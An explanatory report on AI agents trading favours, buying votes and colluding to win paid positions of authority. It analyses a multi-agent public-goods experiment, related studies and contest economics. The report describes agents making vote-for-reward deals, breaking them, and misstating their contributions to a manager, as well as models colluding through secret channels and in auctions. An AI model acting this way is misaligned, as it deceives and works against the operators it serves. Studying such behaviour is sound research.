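# Rent-seeking and collusion among AI agents competing for paid positions of authority

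## What are paid positions of authority among AI agents, and why would an agent want one?

An AI agent is a computer system, today usually a large language model with access to tools, that takes actions and exchanges messages in pursuit of a goal. Companies increasingly run agents in groups, and in many groups one agent has authority to assign the others work, judge their results or divide up a budget. This report calls such a position an *office*. The *operator* is the person or organisation that deploys the agents and bears the consequences. The *salary* is whatever an agent receives for holding the office, whether points, computing time or money.

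When a position is paid and other agents help decide who holds it, a candidate has a reason to offer them favours in exchange for their support. Those favours may use resources that the operator meant for the work. Economists and political scientists have studied such trades among people for decades, but experiments with AI agents are recent and few.

### How agents come to have bosses

The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment with some autonomy, using tools as needed. It uses "agentic AI" only for several co-ordinated agents that break down a large task and work on it together over a longer period.

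Agents can co-ordinate without a hierarchy, and the software company Cursor tried this first. It gave its coding agents equal status and a shared file in which each claimed its tasks. Lin reports in *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* that twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for access to the file. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. Cursor then separated the roles. Planners created tasks, workers carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to go on. Hundreds of workers could then run at once on a single project. So operators have a practical reason to create offices, and would give up some output by doing without them.

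The most common position of authority is manager. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting, for most uses, with a lead agent that plans the work, delegates parts of it and combines the results. A reviewer, or "verifier", accepts another agent's output or sends it back with feedback. An allocator decides who gets money, computing time or bonus points. The manager often does this too.

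An office-holder with more discretion could sell more favours. Anthropic warns, in the context of quality control, that a verifier told only to check whether the output is good will approve nearly anything. A reviewer with such vague criteria can also do more for a friend than one that must apply a fixed set of tests. How long the agents last matters too. Some systems start a subordinate agent for one job and end it when the job is done. An agent can do a favour now and have it returned later only in systems that keep the same workers through many assignments.

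In most such systems, the designer assigns positions of authority in advance and nobody votes. Cursor's newer system, for example, gives planning to expensive models and execution to cheap ones. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that in one test the planner wrote a small share of the text but accounted for two thirds of the cost.

### What pay can mean for an AI

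That bill was a cost of running the planner. The planner gained nothing from it, so it was not a salary in the sense used here.

The simplest salary is points in a game. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (Seyedin, Yun et al., 2026) describes a simulation called the Hierarchical Game, in which five agents each receive 20 tokens a round and decide how many to put into a common pool. The game multiplies the pool by 1.6 and divides it equally. One agent, the manager, sees what each of the others contributed and can punish or reward them. In the salaried version, the manager also receives 5 extra tokens a round. These tokens are points, not the pieces of text by which companies bill for language models. They buy nothing outside the game and matter to an agent only because its instructions tell it to collect them.

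Reward in training, unlike payment, is a number that the model cannot spend. The training procedure uses it to adjust the model so that behaviour which scored well becomes more frequent. If holding an office raised the score and favours won the office, training would strengthen the habit of offering favours, even though no one had asked for it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), a survey of how groups of AI systems can go wrong, makes the same point about markets, where pricing systems may learn to collude simply because collusion is profitable.

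An office may also come with a budget of computing time or money. In theory, this form of compensation has the widest appeal, since more resources help with almost any task an agent might have. Finally, an agent may hold money for a user. If a firm's purchasing agent earns a fee for chairing a group of such agents, the fee belongs to the firm, and the agent's interest in the chair derives from the firm's.

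### Does the agent need to want it?

In the Hierarchical Game, the prompt instructs each agent to maximise its own total earnings, so an agent that seeks a salaried office is following its instructions. Seyedin and colleagues found that some models made private deals only when the office carried a salary. This is evidence about agents instructed to act selfishly, and an agent that writes software for a company normally has no such instruction.

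*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the planner, executor and reviewer in a coding system have different functions but no objectives of their own, and exist to serve the collective goal. If that is right, an agent in such a system gains nothing from holding a position of authority and has no reason to campaign for one. This is the main reason to doubt that rent-seeking and collusion over these positions would arise in ordinary systems.

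It may well describe what the designers intended, but whether the agents behave accordingly is an empirical question, and there are some reasons for caution. Agents can pick up goals that nobody spelled out. Those in *Trilemma* (2026) received only a broad instruction to handle a staffing task and had to infer the rest from private messages. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave some members of co-operating groups a secret channel without prompting them to collude, and most of the models tested showed some propensity to do so. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) recounts a case outside any simulation, in which agents that OpenAI had set to work independently formed a hierarchy with a boss that assigned jobs.

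None of these cases involved agents competing for a salaried post. The cases weaken the assumption that agents will keep to the roles their operator assigns if they haven't been told to act selfishly, but they don't show that agents seek office for the pay.

### Five agents choose a manager

The vocabulary for these trades comes from the study of human politics and is easiest to learn from a small example. Five agents, A to E, play by the rules of the Hierarchical Game. They elect a manager every five rounds, and the candidate with the most votes wins. Candidates may vote for themselves and send private messages. The manager earns a salary of 5 tokens a round, or 25 a term.

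Suppose 2 tokens a round would be enough to compensate an agent for doing the job. Then 10 of the 25 tokens are needed to get the work done, and the other 15 are *rent*, the part of an office's value beyond what is needed. *Rent-seeking* is spending effort or resources on capturing those 15 tokens instead of on producing something.

Now A writes privately to B and C, promising each of them one reward token per round in return for their votes. This is a *side deal*, a private exchange of favours that the operator did not ask for. It is also *vote-buying*, because it trades a private benefit for a vote. Counting its own, A has three of the five votes and cannot lose. Each reward token comes out of the manager's own earnings but adds three tokens to the recipient's. Over the term, A pays 10 tokens, B and C receive 15 each, and A still ends up 5 tokens ahead. The operator has in effect tripled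 the bribe through a mechanism meant to encourage work. Without the salary, the same deal would leave A 20 tokens worse off.

If A does this at every election, rewarding only the agents that keep voting for it, the relationship is *clientelism*. Hicken (2011), in *Clientelism*, identifies it by two features: the benefits go to particular recipients, and they depend on getting something in return. The survey *Political Clientelism* gives the patron's test as "did you/will you support me?" When the benefit is a post, as when A makes B the reviewer in return for B's vote, the usual word is *patronage*. In *logrolling*, agents trade votes for votes. For example, B votes for A as manager and A votes for B as reviewer, and neither pays the other any tokens.

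*Collusion* is the broadest of these terms, and covers any coordination that benefits some agents and harms the operator or other agents. It can happen without an election, as when a reviewer passes a manager's faulty work in exchange for a good rating. Most definitions of collusion among people and firms include secrecy and some intent to collude, but as *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* points out, intent can be hard to ascribe to a simple AI system, and the harm may be the same without intent.

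Much of the bargaining among the five is harmless or even useful. C might privately offer to write the documentation if D, which is better at testing, takes over the tests. The operator did not ask for this swap but benefits from it. Seyedin and colleagues therefore count messages that agree on how much everyone should contribute as coordination, and reserve "deal offers" for explicit exchanges of votes for rewards. A candidate can also make a *programmatic promise*, which offers rewards that don't depend on votes. For example, A might announce that the two highest contributors in each round will get one token each, however they voted. A would spend as much as it did on B and C, but the tokens would reward work.

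Harmful exchanges, then, differ from the rest in their effect. Nakamura and colleagues measure this by calling a coalition collusive if it pushes the group's result on the operator's objective at least a set amount below its normal level. When all five agents contribute their full 20 tokens, the multiplied pool comes to 160. If D and E see that rewards no longer follow work and halve their contributions, the pool comes to 128, and A's deal has lost the operator 32 tokens. But if B and C were the hardest workers anyway, and D and E carry on as before, the measured loss is zero.

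The measure requires a comparison run without the coalition, which an operator may not have. It also ignores losses that fall only on other agents, which are real losses if D and E hold money for their own users. A single message rarely shows whether a manager that privately offers a reward for support is buying a vote or putting together an effective team. Seyedin and colleagues concede that the two are hard to tell apart from outside.

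### A shopkeeper elects the wrong chief executive

Most of the evidence about such trades comes from fairly simple simulations. Lee and colleagues note that experiments on agents with competing interests often involve only two agents and fixed rules of interaction. The Hierarchical Game is richer, but Seyedin and colleagues ran each condition only five times, and their agents have no way to leave the group. Deployed agents have often had little room for politics. The Decoder cites a study from late 2025 in which 68 percent of agents in production completed at most ten steps before a human intervened.

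Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a real deployment in which an AI agent held a position of authority. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office with an AI shopkeeper nicknamed Claudius, a modified version of the company's Claude model. Claudius lost money at first, partly because staff talked it into discounts. For the second phase, the team gave it a manager, a chief-executive agent named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets, and Claudius had to report to it and get its approval for financial decisions. The post was unpaid but gave Cash discretion over money. Cash refused more than a hundred requests for lenient treatment of customers and granted about eight times as many.

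The team had already chosen the agent for the job, and Claudius helped run a staff vote on what to call it. An employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague told Claudius that their entire part of the organisation had voted for this name, and Claudius accepted the claim without evidence. The colleague then proposed changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir". Claudius seems to have confused naming the chief executive with choosing one, and announced that Mihir had been elected to run the business. The human overseers had to take back control and give the post to Cash.

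This was not a case of agents trading votes, because the person who nearly took the office was a human, the whole thing was something of a prank, and no one offered Claudius a favour. The procedure was weak because the agent that would have to answer to the new chief executive also accepted the vote totals, on one person's word, and nothing fixed what the vote was about. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the models to be helpful, which left them acting like a friend who wants to be nice. An agent like that can give an office away without wanting anything for itself, and cutting the salary would not have stopped it, since the job had no salary. The overseers could undo the result because they had kept the power to overrule it.

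## What happened when researchers paid the manager?

Unlike Anthropic's shop, whose chief executive drew no salary, the Hierarchical Game can show how pay affects the contest for an office. Seyedin, Yun, Weller and Babaei ran its elections with an unpaid manager, a salaried manager, and a manager that had to pay for the post. Agents made more private offers when the post carried a salary. But the figures support a narrower conclusion than the researchers draw, and it is unclear how many of the offers were bribes.

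### The rules

A game lasts 20 rounds. If agent $i$ puts $c_i$ of its 20 tokens into the common pool, which grows by a factor of 1.6 before the five agents share it, that agent ends the round with

$$20 - c_i + \frac{1.6}{5}\,(c_1 + c_2 + c_3 + c_4 + c_5)$$

tokens. Each token in the pool returns 0.32 tokens to the agent that gave it and 0.32 to each of the other four. The group gains 0.6 tokens and the giver loses 0.68. If all five agents contribute everything, each ends the round with 32 tokens instead of 20. An agent that keeps its tokens while the rest contribute everything ends with 45.6.

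Economists call this a public goods game and have long run it with people. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) notes that people's contributions usually start fairly high and decline as the game repeats. It also describes how researchers have tried to sustain contributions by letting players punish or reward one another.

In the Hierarchical Game, only the manager can punish and reward other agents. It has 10 tokens for punishment and 10 for rewards. Each punishment token lowers its target's payoff by three, and each reward token raises it by three. An agent gains 13.6 by keeping all 20 of its own tokens. Five punishment tokens take away 15, which turns that gain into a loss, so the manager can make complete free-riding unprofitable for two agents at once but not for four.

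Before each vote, held every five rounds, the manager defends its record and the candidates make speeches. Each round, an agent may also send one public message and one private message to an agent of its choice.

Seyedin and colleagues tested Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, Grok, DeepSeek and Qwen. In the experiment on pay, all five agents in a group ran on the same model. A salaried manager received 5 extra tokens a round, while a manager in the "costly" version lost 3. The study's twelve experiments also varied who could talk to whom, how the manager got the post, and who could see its punishments. They report five trials per set-up in their list of limitations, but two to five in their appendix.

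### Three models began to make offers

The table gives the number of private deal offers per 100 agent-rounds, where an agent-round is one agent playing one round. A full game has exactly 100 agent-rounds, so each figure is also the average number of offers per game.

| Model | No salary | Salary of 5 tokens a round |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 12.0 | 26.0 |
| Claude | 20.0 | 23.8 |
| Gemini | 0 | 7.2 |
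| DeepSeek | 0 | 4.2 |
| Grok | 0 | 1.4 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 |

Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began trading favours only when the manager's job was paid, according to Seyedin and colleagues' own figures. The researchers write that five of the six models did so, but Claude and Qwen were already making offers when the post was unpaid. The salary raised Claude's rate of offers by about a fifth and more than doubled Qwen's.

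Some of the increases are more convincing than others. If each version ran for five games, Grok's average of 1.4 is only seven messages in total. Claude's increase is 19 messages, which could all have come from a single game. It is harder to attribute to chance Qwen's increase from about 60 offers to 130, or Gemini's from none to 36. But Seyedin and colleagues publish averages without showing how much the games varied, so nobody can calculate how likely chance is to have produced these increases.

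The zeros also don't hold across all unpaid games. DeepSeek averaged 2.1 deal offers per 100 agent-rounds across all twelve experiments, and 4.2 in its salaried games. The salaried games could account for the overall average alone only if they made up half of everything DeepSeek played, but they were one set-up among more than a dozen. DeepSeek must therefore have made offers in other games, where the office paid nothing. Even GPT-4o, with zeros in both columns, averaged 0.5 overall. These models, then, sometimes offer deals without a salary at stake, and the contrast between "never" and "sometimes" depends partly on which unpaid games serve as the comparison.

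Offers became rarer in the costly version, where the manager had to pay for its post, which supports the idea that money matters. Seyedin and colleagues then raised the charge from 3 tokens to 5 and found little difference. Claude agents, for example, sent 29.0 private messages of all kinds per 100 agent-rounds at the lower charge and 29.3 at the higher. They conclude that whether the role pays or costs matters, but the exact amount does not. However, they tested only one salary. A salary of 1 token might have produced no deals and a salary of 50 many, as the economist Gordon Tullock's theory of rent-seeking would predict.

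### Were the offers bribes?

Seyedin and colleagues define a deal offer as an explicit exchange of votes for rewards, but their printed examples fit that definition loosely. In one, a Claude agent running for manager writes, "If elected, I'll advocate for high contributions and reward those who cooperate." It then asks for the recipient's vote. This is close to a programmatic promise, because the rewards would go to agents that cooperate, whether or not they voted for the candidate. A Qwen agent offers to contribute 10 tokens if the recipient does the same. The examples from Gemini and GPT-4o also propose matching contributions. None of these three examples mentions a vote, so by the paper's definitions they belong under "coordination".

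Some messages in other categories look more political. Seyedin and colleagues classify one message as coalition-building because a Claude agent proposes continuing an "alliance" with another steady contributor. They also count 13 threats, all from Claude agents campaigning for manager. But in the one they quote, the agent pledges that free-riders will face consequences, which an operator might welcome.

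Four examples can't show what hundreds of messages contained, but they suggest another explanation for the rise. An agent that wants a paid post has a reason to campaign harder, and campaigning produces messages like the one from the Claude candidate. If those count as deals, the salary increased canvassing, and the share that was vote-buying is unknown. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked the message categories against human judgement.

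### The agents were told to earn

Seyedin and colleagues list "corruption when the job pays" among the human problems that their agents reproduced. But a corrupt official breaks a duty to somebody, and these agents had no such duty. They were instructed to maximise their own total earnings, and the description of the election they received included the line "candidates may send private deal messages". An agent that offered a reward for a vote was using a permitted move to reach its assigned goal.

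The agents had the same goal and the same permission with and without the salary, so neither alone can explain the difference between the two columns. GPT-4o agents received the same text and made no offers in either version. The prompt may explain why there was any dealing, but the amount depended on the salary and the model.

A differently worded prompt might have changed the effect of the salary. In *Prompt framing governs LLM default following in collective-action settings*, Montero-Porras, Abels and Lenaerts (2026) asked seven models how many tokens they would take from a shared resource or give to a common project, with a suggested number already filled in. The same model could follow the suggestion closely under one wording and almost ignore it under another. Models followed it least when the prompt emphasized that they could pick whatever number they preferred. "May send" also gives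 permission, so on this evidence it may not have influenced the agents very strongly. Still, it presented private deals as an option, and an agent that had never read the phrase might not have proposed one.

The salary changed the prompt as well as the payoffs. In the paid version, every agent read a sentence about the manager's 5 extra tokens, which may have drawn its attention to the position. If attention were the whole explanation, however, the sentence about the manager's costs should have increased deals too, but deals fell.

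Small differences in wording can have larger effects when agents respond to one another. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, tested this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players earns more by betraying the other, but both earn more if neither betrays than if both do. They wrote the same character description in different formats and ran 30 games with each. Between two copies of GPT-5.2, cooperation fell from 98.2 percent with the plain format to 23.0 percent with a more descriptive one. Against opponents that followed fixed strategies, the same change moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 27 percentage points on average. Interaction also magnified the effect for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, but slightly reduced it for DeepSeek.

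In the Hierarchical Game, five agents exchange messages for 20 rounds, and Seyedin and colleagues used one wording for each version. They acknowledge that their findings are properties of particular models under particular prompts. If the salary effect persisted across several rewordings, and in a prompt without the phrase about private deals, that would be much stronger evidence than more games with the same text.

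### Most deals fell through

Seyedin and colleagues could trace some deals from the promise to the vote to the reward. Both sides kept their word in only 18 percent of these deals. The voter broke 39 percent of them and the manager broke 33 percent. The researchers don't account for the remaining 10 percent, but some of those candidates may have lost and had nothing to give.

The manager has the advantage because it receives the vote before deciding whether to give the reward. If, as seems likely, a deal counts as broken by the manager only when the voter had already done its part, then voters delivered in at least 51 percent of the traced deals, and managers gave the promised reward in about a third of those. Claude's deals were more likely to hold than Qwen's. Seyedin and colleagues note that the game has no reputation system. Adding one might give both sides more reason to keep their word.

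A broken deal harms an operator less than a completed one, because the manager's reward tokens remain available for agents that worked. The number of offers therefore overstates how much of the reward budget went to buying votes. Agents also don't have to give up tokens or skip work to make an offer, because each has a private message to use every round. The Hierarchical Game can therefore measure how ready agents are to bargain for an office, but not how much they would sacrifice to win it.

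### The manager nearly always won again

In groups that ran on a single model, the manager won all 27 elections. In groups of different models, the office changed hands in 4 of 48 elections, and each time it passed between a Claude agent and a Grok agent.

Seyedin and colleagues found that incumbent managers won because the opposition split its votes among several candidates, not because everyone supported the incumbent. Suppose three challengers each vote for themselves, while the fourth agent and the incumbent both vote for the incumbent. The incumbent wins with two votes out of five. Under plurality rule, a manager in that position needs only one ally, and it could afford to pay that ally well out of its salary of 25 tokens a term.

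But the manager drew no salary in these games, so the elections aren't evidence that pay entrenches managers. Bought votes are also unlikely to explain 27 victories in a row, because voters broke so many of their promises.

Seyedin and colleagues describe the pattern as extreme incumbency bias, but it could also reflect sensible voting. Mixed groups with an elected manager cooperated 99 to 100 percent of the time, so a challenger had little to improve. In groups of identical models, the challenger was the same model as the manager, so voters had no obvious reason to expect it to manage better.

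This defence doesn't cover every group. A group can score 100 percent on the measure of cooperation and still have room to contribute much more. GPT-4o agents did so in games without a manager, where they contributed only 10 of their 20 tokens. With a manager that paid 3 tokens a round for its post, they contributed 14.8. A GPT-4o manager that persuaded its group to contribute everything would have raised everyone's earnings, so an agent told to maximise its earnings should have looked for one.

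Seyedin and colleagues conclude from the few turnovers in mixed groups that diversity "appears to be a governance requirement". The numbers are too small to support that. If managers of single-model groups were as likely to lose as managers of mixed groups, who lost one election in twelve, there would still be about a 10 percent chance of seeing no defeats in 27 elections. Even that calculation assumes the elections were independent. The 27 may come from as few as seven games, since a 20-round game has room for at most four elections, and a group that re-elected its manager once was probably likely to do so again.

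### Did the group lose anything?

The number of deals does not explain why some groups earned more than others under a paid manager, which weakens the case against paying one. When Seyedin and colleagues ranked the models by how much their groups earned, Claude came first and Qwen last, and those two made by far the most offers.

The totals behind such rankings are hard to reconcile with the rules. Without rewards, five agents can gain at most 1,200 tokens over 20 rounds compared with contributing nothing, and only if they all contribute everything. In another experiment, Seyedin and colleagues installed a permanent manager from one model over four workers from another. They report that these managers gave no rewards or punishments, yet the six groups gained between 1,254 and 1,520 tokens. In one group, a Qwen manager led Claude workers that contributed 10 tokens each per round. Even if the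 manager contributed all 20 of its own, the group could gain only 720 under the formula, but the reported gain is 1,261. The totals must include some payment that the published formula leaves out, so the rankings are more useful than the amounts.

The same caution applies to the comparison between paid and charged managers. Every model's group earned more with a paid manager, but the salary itself adds 100 tokens over a game and the charge removes 60, so the totals could differ even if the agents worked the same way.

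Seyedin and colleagues also compared unpaid managers that held the post permanently, won it in an election, or took turns by round. Elections produced the highest earnings for Gemini and Qwen groups and the lowest for Claude, DeepSeek and GPT-4o groups. Grok groups did best with a permanent manager. Claude always ranked first and Qwen last, but Gemini groups overtook Grok groups when managers were elected or took turns, so Seyedin and colleagues' statement that the order of the models was the same under every arrangement is not quite right. These results don't suggest that voting produced better management. Agents have no reason to buy votes when the post rotates automatically, so an operator could have used rotation to prevent vote buying in this game without clearly lowering earnings.

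The operator might not need a manager for some groups of models. When agents could send public messages but had no manager, cooperation rose from 4.5 to 95 percent among Grok agents and from 55.5 to 99.5 percent among Gemini agents. Among Qwen agents it reached only 55.5 percent, up from zero. In mixed groups without a manager, cooperation ranged from 80.5 to 90 percent if they included a single Qwen agent alongside four different models, and reached 99.5 percent if they didn't. A group of four Claude agents and one Qwen agent also reached 99.5 percent.

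Which model is the manager can matter a great deal. In the experiment with permanent managers, workers mostly kept their own habits. Claude and Grok workers cooperated fully under every manager, and Qwen workers did so 91 to 95 percent of the time. Seyedin and colleagues therefore describe the manager's influence as marginal. Yet Claude workers contributed 10.0 tokens under a Qwen manager and 19.9 under a Grok manager, so the operator got only about half as much from them under Qwen. Each pairing ran only twice, but if the difference is real, deals could do their main damage by putting a poor manager in office, even if the bribes were small or never paid.

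### When others can see the punishments

Another experiment varied how much the agents learned about the manager's decisions. In the transparent version, everyone saw whom the manager had punished or rewarded, by how much, and why it had punished them. In the hidden version, only the affected agent saw this information. In the anonymous version, a punished agent saw that it had lost tokens, but not who had punished it or why. Since only the manager could punish, the agent could often have guessed who was responsible.

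Seyedin and colleagues then measured deception, which they define as the share of messages in which an agent's stated contribution differed from its actual one. Among Claude agents, the rate was zero when punishment was transparent, 0.6 percent when it was hidden and 2.0 percent when it was anonymous. The corresponding rates for Grok agents were zero, 2.6 and 4.3 percent. GPT-4o agents went from zero with transparent punishment to 2.4 percent with anonymous punishment. The rate for DeepSeek agents was zero in every version. The rate for Qwen agents barely changed, from 21.4 percent with transparent punishment to 21.7 percent with anonymous punishment. Gemini agents deceived most when punishment was hidden, at 11.3 percent, compared with 7.3 percent when it was anonymous and 4.2 percent when it was transparent.

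Seyedin and colleagues read this as evidence that openness keeps most models honest. Qwen is a large exception, so an operator can't rely on openness without knowing which model it has deployed. The changes for Claude, GPT-4o and Grok are all under five points, and Seyedin and colleagues advise caution about differences of a few points. Their detection method also turns vague statements into numbers. For example, it treats "I believe in cooperation" as a promise to contribute about 17.5 tokens, so an agent that wrote this and gave 10 could count as deceptive. Their appendix lists only Claude, GPT-4o, Grok and Qwen for the hidden and anonymous games, so the source of the Gemini and DeepSeek figures is unclear.

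GPT-4o helped detect deception, although it was also one of the six subjects. Seyedin and colleagues acknowledge that it may have favoured its own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) had four families of open models compare pairs of answers, and each family favoured answers from models in the same family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Those figures are only a rough guide, because choosing the better of two answers is a different task from spotting a false statement. But the deception rates recorded for GPT-4o agents were so low that even slight leniency could have hidden part of their deception.

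The experiment measured false statements about contributions, not side deals, so it bears only indirectly on vote-buying. Transparency might well affect side deals too, because agents who can see which workers the manager rewards can notice when the manager's supporters receive tokens that harder workers don't. These figures can't show whether this would reduce the number of offers or only make the agents choose better excuses.

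### Who the results apply to

All the players were AI agents, though Seyedin and colleagues told some of them that they were playing with people. This made no difference to cooperation for five of the six models. The exception was Qwen, whose agents cooperated 96.5 percent of the time when they believed that all the others were human and 88.5 percent when they didn't know. Revealing the names of the models in a group also changed nothing. Seyedin and colleagues suggest that the patterns may therefore carry over to mixed teams of people and AI agents. Testing this would require real people, since a human colleague might refuse a deal, report it, or be better at enforcing it.

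The models also quickly became outdated. Seyedin and colleagues ran their tests in June 2026. OpenAI (2026) had withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, on the same day as versions of its successor GPT-5, though developers could still use it. By June, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares models, was already ranking GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. In November, the company's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed Claude Fable 5.2 first, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Carbon, none of which existed when the researchers ran the Hierarchical Game.

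Newer, more capable models might see more easily that a private deal harms the group, or they might design deals that hold. *Corrupted by Reasoning* gives some reason to worry, since it found that models trained to reason before answering tended to free-ride in public goods games. Repeating the salary experiment with GPT-4o's successors would be especially useful, because GPT-4o was the only model that made no offers for a paid post.

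## How much will agents spend to win an office?

The Hierarchical Game left open how much an agent would give up to become manager. Economists have studied this question for people and firms since the 1960s. In their models, rivals for a paid post can together spend most of what it pays, and in laboratory contests people's combined spending has often exceeded the prize. But the models assume that contestants pay for their own campaigns, which is often untrue of AI agents.

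### Why a transfer can be costly

Economists once had reason to think that monopolies did little harm. Econlib's *Gordon Tullock* recounts an estimate that monopoly cost the United States about 0.1 percent of its gross national product in the 1950s. The estimate left out the monopolists' extra profit because that money was only transferred from their customers.

In 1967, Gordon Tullock objected in *The Welfare Costs of Tariffs, Monopolies, and Theft* that people spend real resources to obtain such transfers. A theft only moves property from one person to another, but the thief spends time on it and the neighbours buy locks. Tollison (2012) states the general principle in *The economic theory of rent seeking* that a transfer becomes a social cost when people use up effort and resources to capture it.

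Anne Krueger coined the term "rent-seeking" in 1974, in a study of import licences. Where a government handed out licences in proportion to factory capacity, a firm could profit from building capacity it would never use. According to Econlib's *Anne O. Krueger*, she estimated that rents from regulation came to 7.3 percent of India's national income in 1964, and rents from import licences to 15 percent of Turkey's gross national product in 1968. Marginal Revolution's *Corruption and the history of development economics* (2012) cautions that such figures measure what the licences were worth, which is an upper limit on what firms spent to get them.

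The legal scholar Richard Posner went further in 1975, arguing that if anyone can compete to become the monopolist, rivals will spend until they have used up the entire expected profit. Tullock's 1980 contest model shows that this need not happen and gives a formula for how much of the profit they will use up.

### Five candidates compete for 25 tokens

The contest works like a raffle. Candidates buy as many tickets as they like, nobody gets a refund, and each candidate's chance of winning equals its share of the tickets. Sheremeta (2013), in *Overbidding and Heterogeneous Behavior in Contest Experiments*, sets out the standard solution. Let $V$ be the value of the office, $x$ what one candidate spends, and $S$ what all its rivals spend together. The candidate's expected gain is

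$$\frac{x}{x+S}\,V - x.$$

It pays to spend another token as long as the token adds more than one token to the first term. The candidate should therefore stop where the slope of that term equals one:

$$\frac{S}{(x+S)^2}\,V = 1.$$

If there are $n$ identical candidates, they all spend the same amount, so $S = (n-1)x$ and $x + S = nx$. Putting these into the condition gives

$$\frac{(n-1)\,x}{n^2x^2}\,V = 1, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \frac{n-1}{n^2}\,V.$$

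Together the candidates spend $V(n-1)/n$.

A term as manager in the Hierarchical Game paid 25 tokens, so $V$ is 25 if the job itself takes no effort. Five candidates would spend 4 tokens each, or 20 in all, and dissipate 80 percent of the rent. Each would have a one-in-five chance of winning 25 tokens, worth 5 on average, which leaves an expected gain of 1 after spending 4. No candidate can do better by changing its spending alone. If the others stay at 4, spending 3 or 5 lowers its expected gain to about 0.95. Two candidates would spend 6.25 each and dissipate 50 percent of the rent, so adding candidates reduces what each one spends but increases the total wasted.

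The result depends on what counts as the value of the office. If the job takes effort worth 10 tokens, only 15 tokens are rent, and five candidates spend 12 in all. Managers in single-model groups stayed in office for all 20 rounds. If candidates expect the first winner to do the same, the first election is worth 100 tokens and they spend 80. They might then spend little on later elections, because challengers that expect to lose have little reason to spend. Economists call this the discouragement effect, and *Experimental Research on Contests* (Sheremeta, 2018) reports that laboratory studies support it.

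Candidates should also spend less when luck plays a larger part in who wins. In a more general version of the model, a candidate's chance depends on its spending raised to a power $r$, and the raffle is the case where $r$ is 1. If $r$ is one half, doubling a candidate's spending less than doubles its weight in the draw, and the five candidates spend 2 tokens each instead of 4. If $r$ is 0, everyone has the same chance and nobody should spend anything.

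### When the highest spender always wins

As $r$ grows without limit, the raffle becomes an *all-pay auction*, in which the highest spender takes the office and the losers get nothing back. No fixed amount is safe, because a candidate that always spent 10 would lose to one that spent 11, and a candidate that expects to lose should spend nothing. In equilibrium, candidates therefore choose their spending at random. With two candidates and an office worth 25, each picks any amount from 0 to 25 with equal likelihood and spends 12.5 on average. Expected total spending is 25, the whole rent, and stays at 25 however many identical candidates enter. In a single contest, the two candidates' total could be anywhere from almost nothing to almost 50.

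Language models could easily end up in a related contest, in which each candidate writes many versions of a campaign speech or work sample and submits the best. *Search Contests* (Ozdenoren and Erkurt, 2026) analyses contests in which every attempt costs something and the best submission wins. With no limit on attempts, total spending again equals the prize. Suppose five candidates compete for a prize of 25 tokens and each draft costs half a token. In the paper's solution, each candidate keeps drafting until it writes one in the top tenth of its possible drafts. That takes ten drafts on average and costs 5 tokens, or 25 for the group. If a draft costs a quarter of a token instead, each candidate writes twenty drafts on average and the group still spends 25 tokens.

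Lowering the price of each attempt doesn't reduce total spending, because the candidates make more attempts. Limiting the number of attempts does reduce it. If each of five candidates may write only four drafts at half a token each, the group can spend at most 10 tokens, which leaves at least 15 of the 25 tokens of rent.

### People overspend

In the first experiment to run Tullock's raffle with people, in 1989, pairs competed for 8 dollars. The formula gives 2 dollars each, and they spent significantly more. In Sheremeta's 2013 survey, 28 of 30 studies found significant overspending. The median excess was 72 percent, and the excess in those 28 studies ranged from 10 to 256 percent. If five candidates for the manager's post overspent by 72 percent, they would together spend 34.4 tokens to win 25.

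The excess grows with the number of contestants. In one experiment in the survey, people spent 30 percent too much in groups of two, 61 percent in groups of four and 230 percent in groups of nine. By the formula, the groups' total spending was about 65 percent, 121 percent and 293 percent of the prize. *Overbidding and heterogeneous behavior in contest experiments* (Chowdhury and Marini, 2024) reuses the data from the 30 studies and also finds that overspending rises with the number of contestants.

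Part of the explanation is error. In another experiment, four people competed for a prize of 120, and the formula implies that each should spend 22.5. Those with a budget of 60 spent 29.3 on average, while those with a budget of 40 spent 21.0. Choosing amounts at random would have produced averages of 30 and 20, respectively. Sheremeta warns that a bigger budget may also make people more willing to spend, apart from any mistakes. Either way, the budget affected spending even though the prize and the competition were the same. If an operator gives agents more than they need for their work, they may spend the surplus on campaigns.

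Some people also seem to enjoy winning. When Sheremeta offered a prize of zero, more than 40 percent of participants still paid to compete for it, and those who paid more also tended to pay more for a real prize. Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta (2014) point out in *A survey of experimental research on contests, all-pay auctions and tournaments* that confusion could explain the link, since someone who makes mistakes when competing for a worthless prize probably does so for a valuable one too.

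The percentages from human contests may not carry over to AI agents, because agents may make different mistakes than people do and it is unclear whether anything in a language model corresponds to enjoying a win. The direction of the effects is probably a better guide, because it follows from the incentives. People spent more in total when the prize was larger or there were more contestants, and less when luck mattered more.

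Rival agents could also underspend rather than overspend if they hold back together. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), two language-model agents bid against each other in auctions of 300 rounds. With one wording of the prompt, they often bid well below what the item was worth to them and kept an average profit of 11.5 percent of its value, while with another they bid nearly the full value and kept 0.6 percent. These were not all-pay auctions, since only the winner paid, but they show that agents facing the same stakes can give up very different amounts. Candidates for manager that held back in the same way would waste less, but they might also have settled among themselves who gets the job, leaving the operator without a real choice.

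### Is a bribe wasted?

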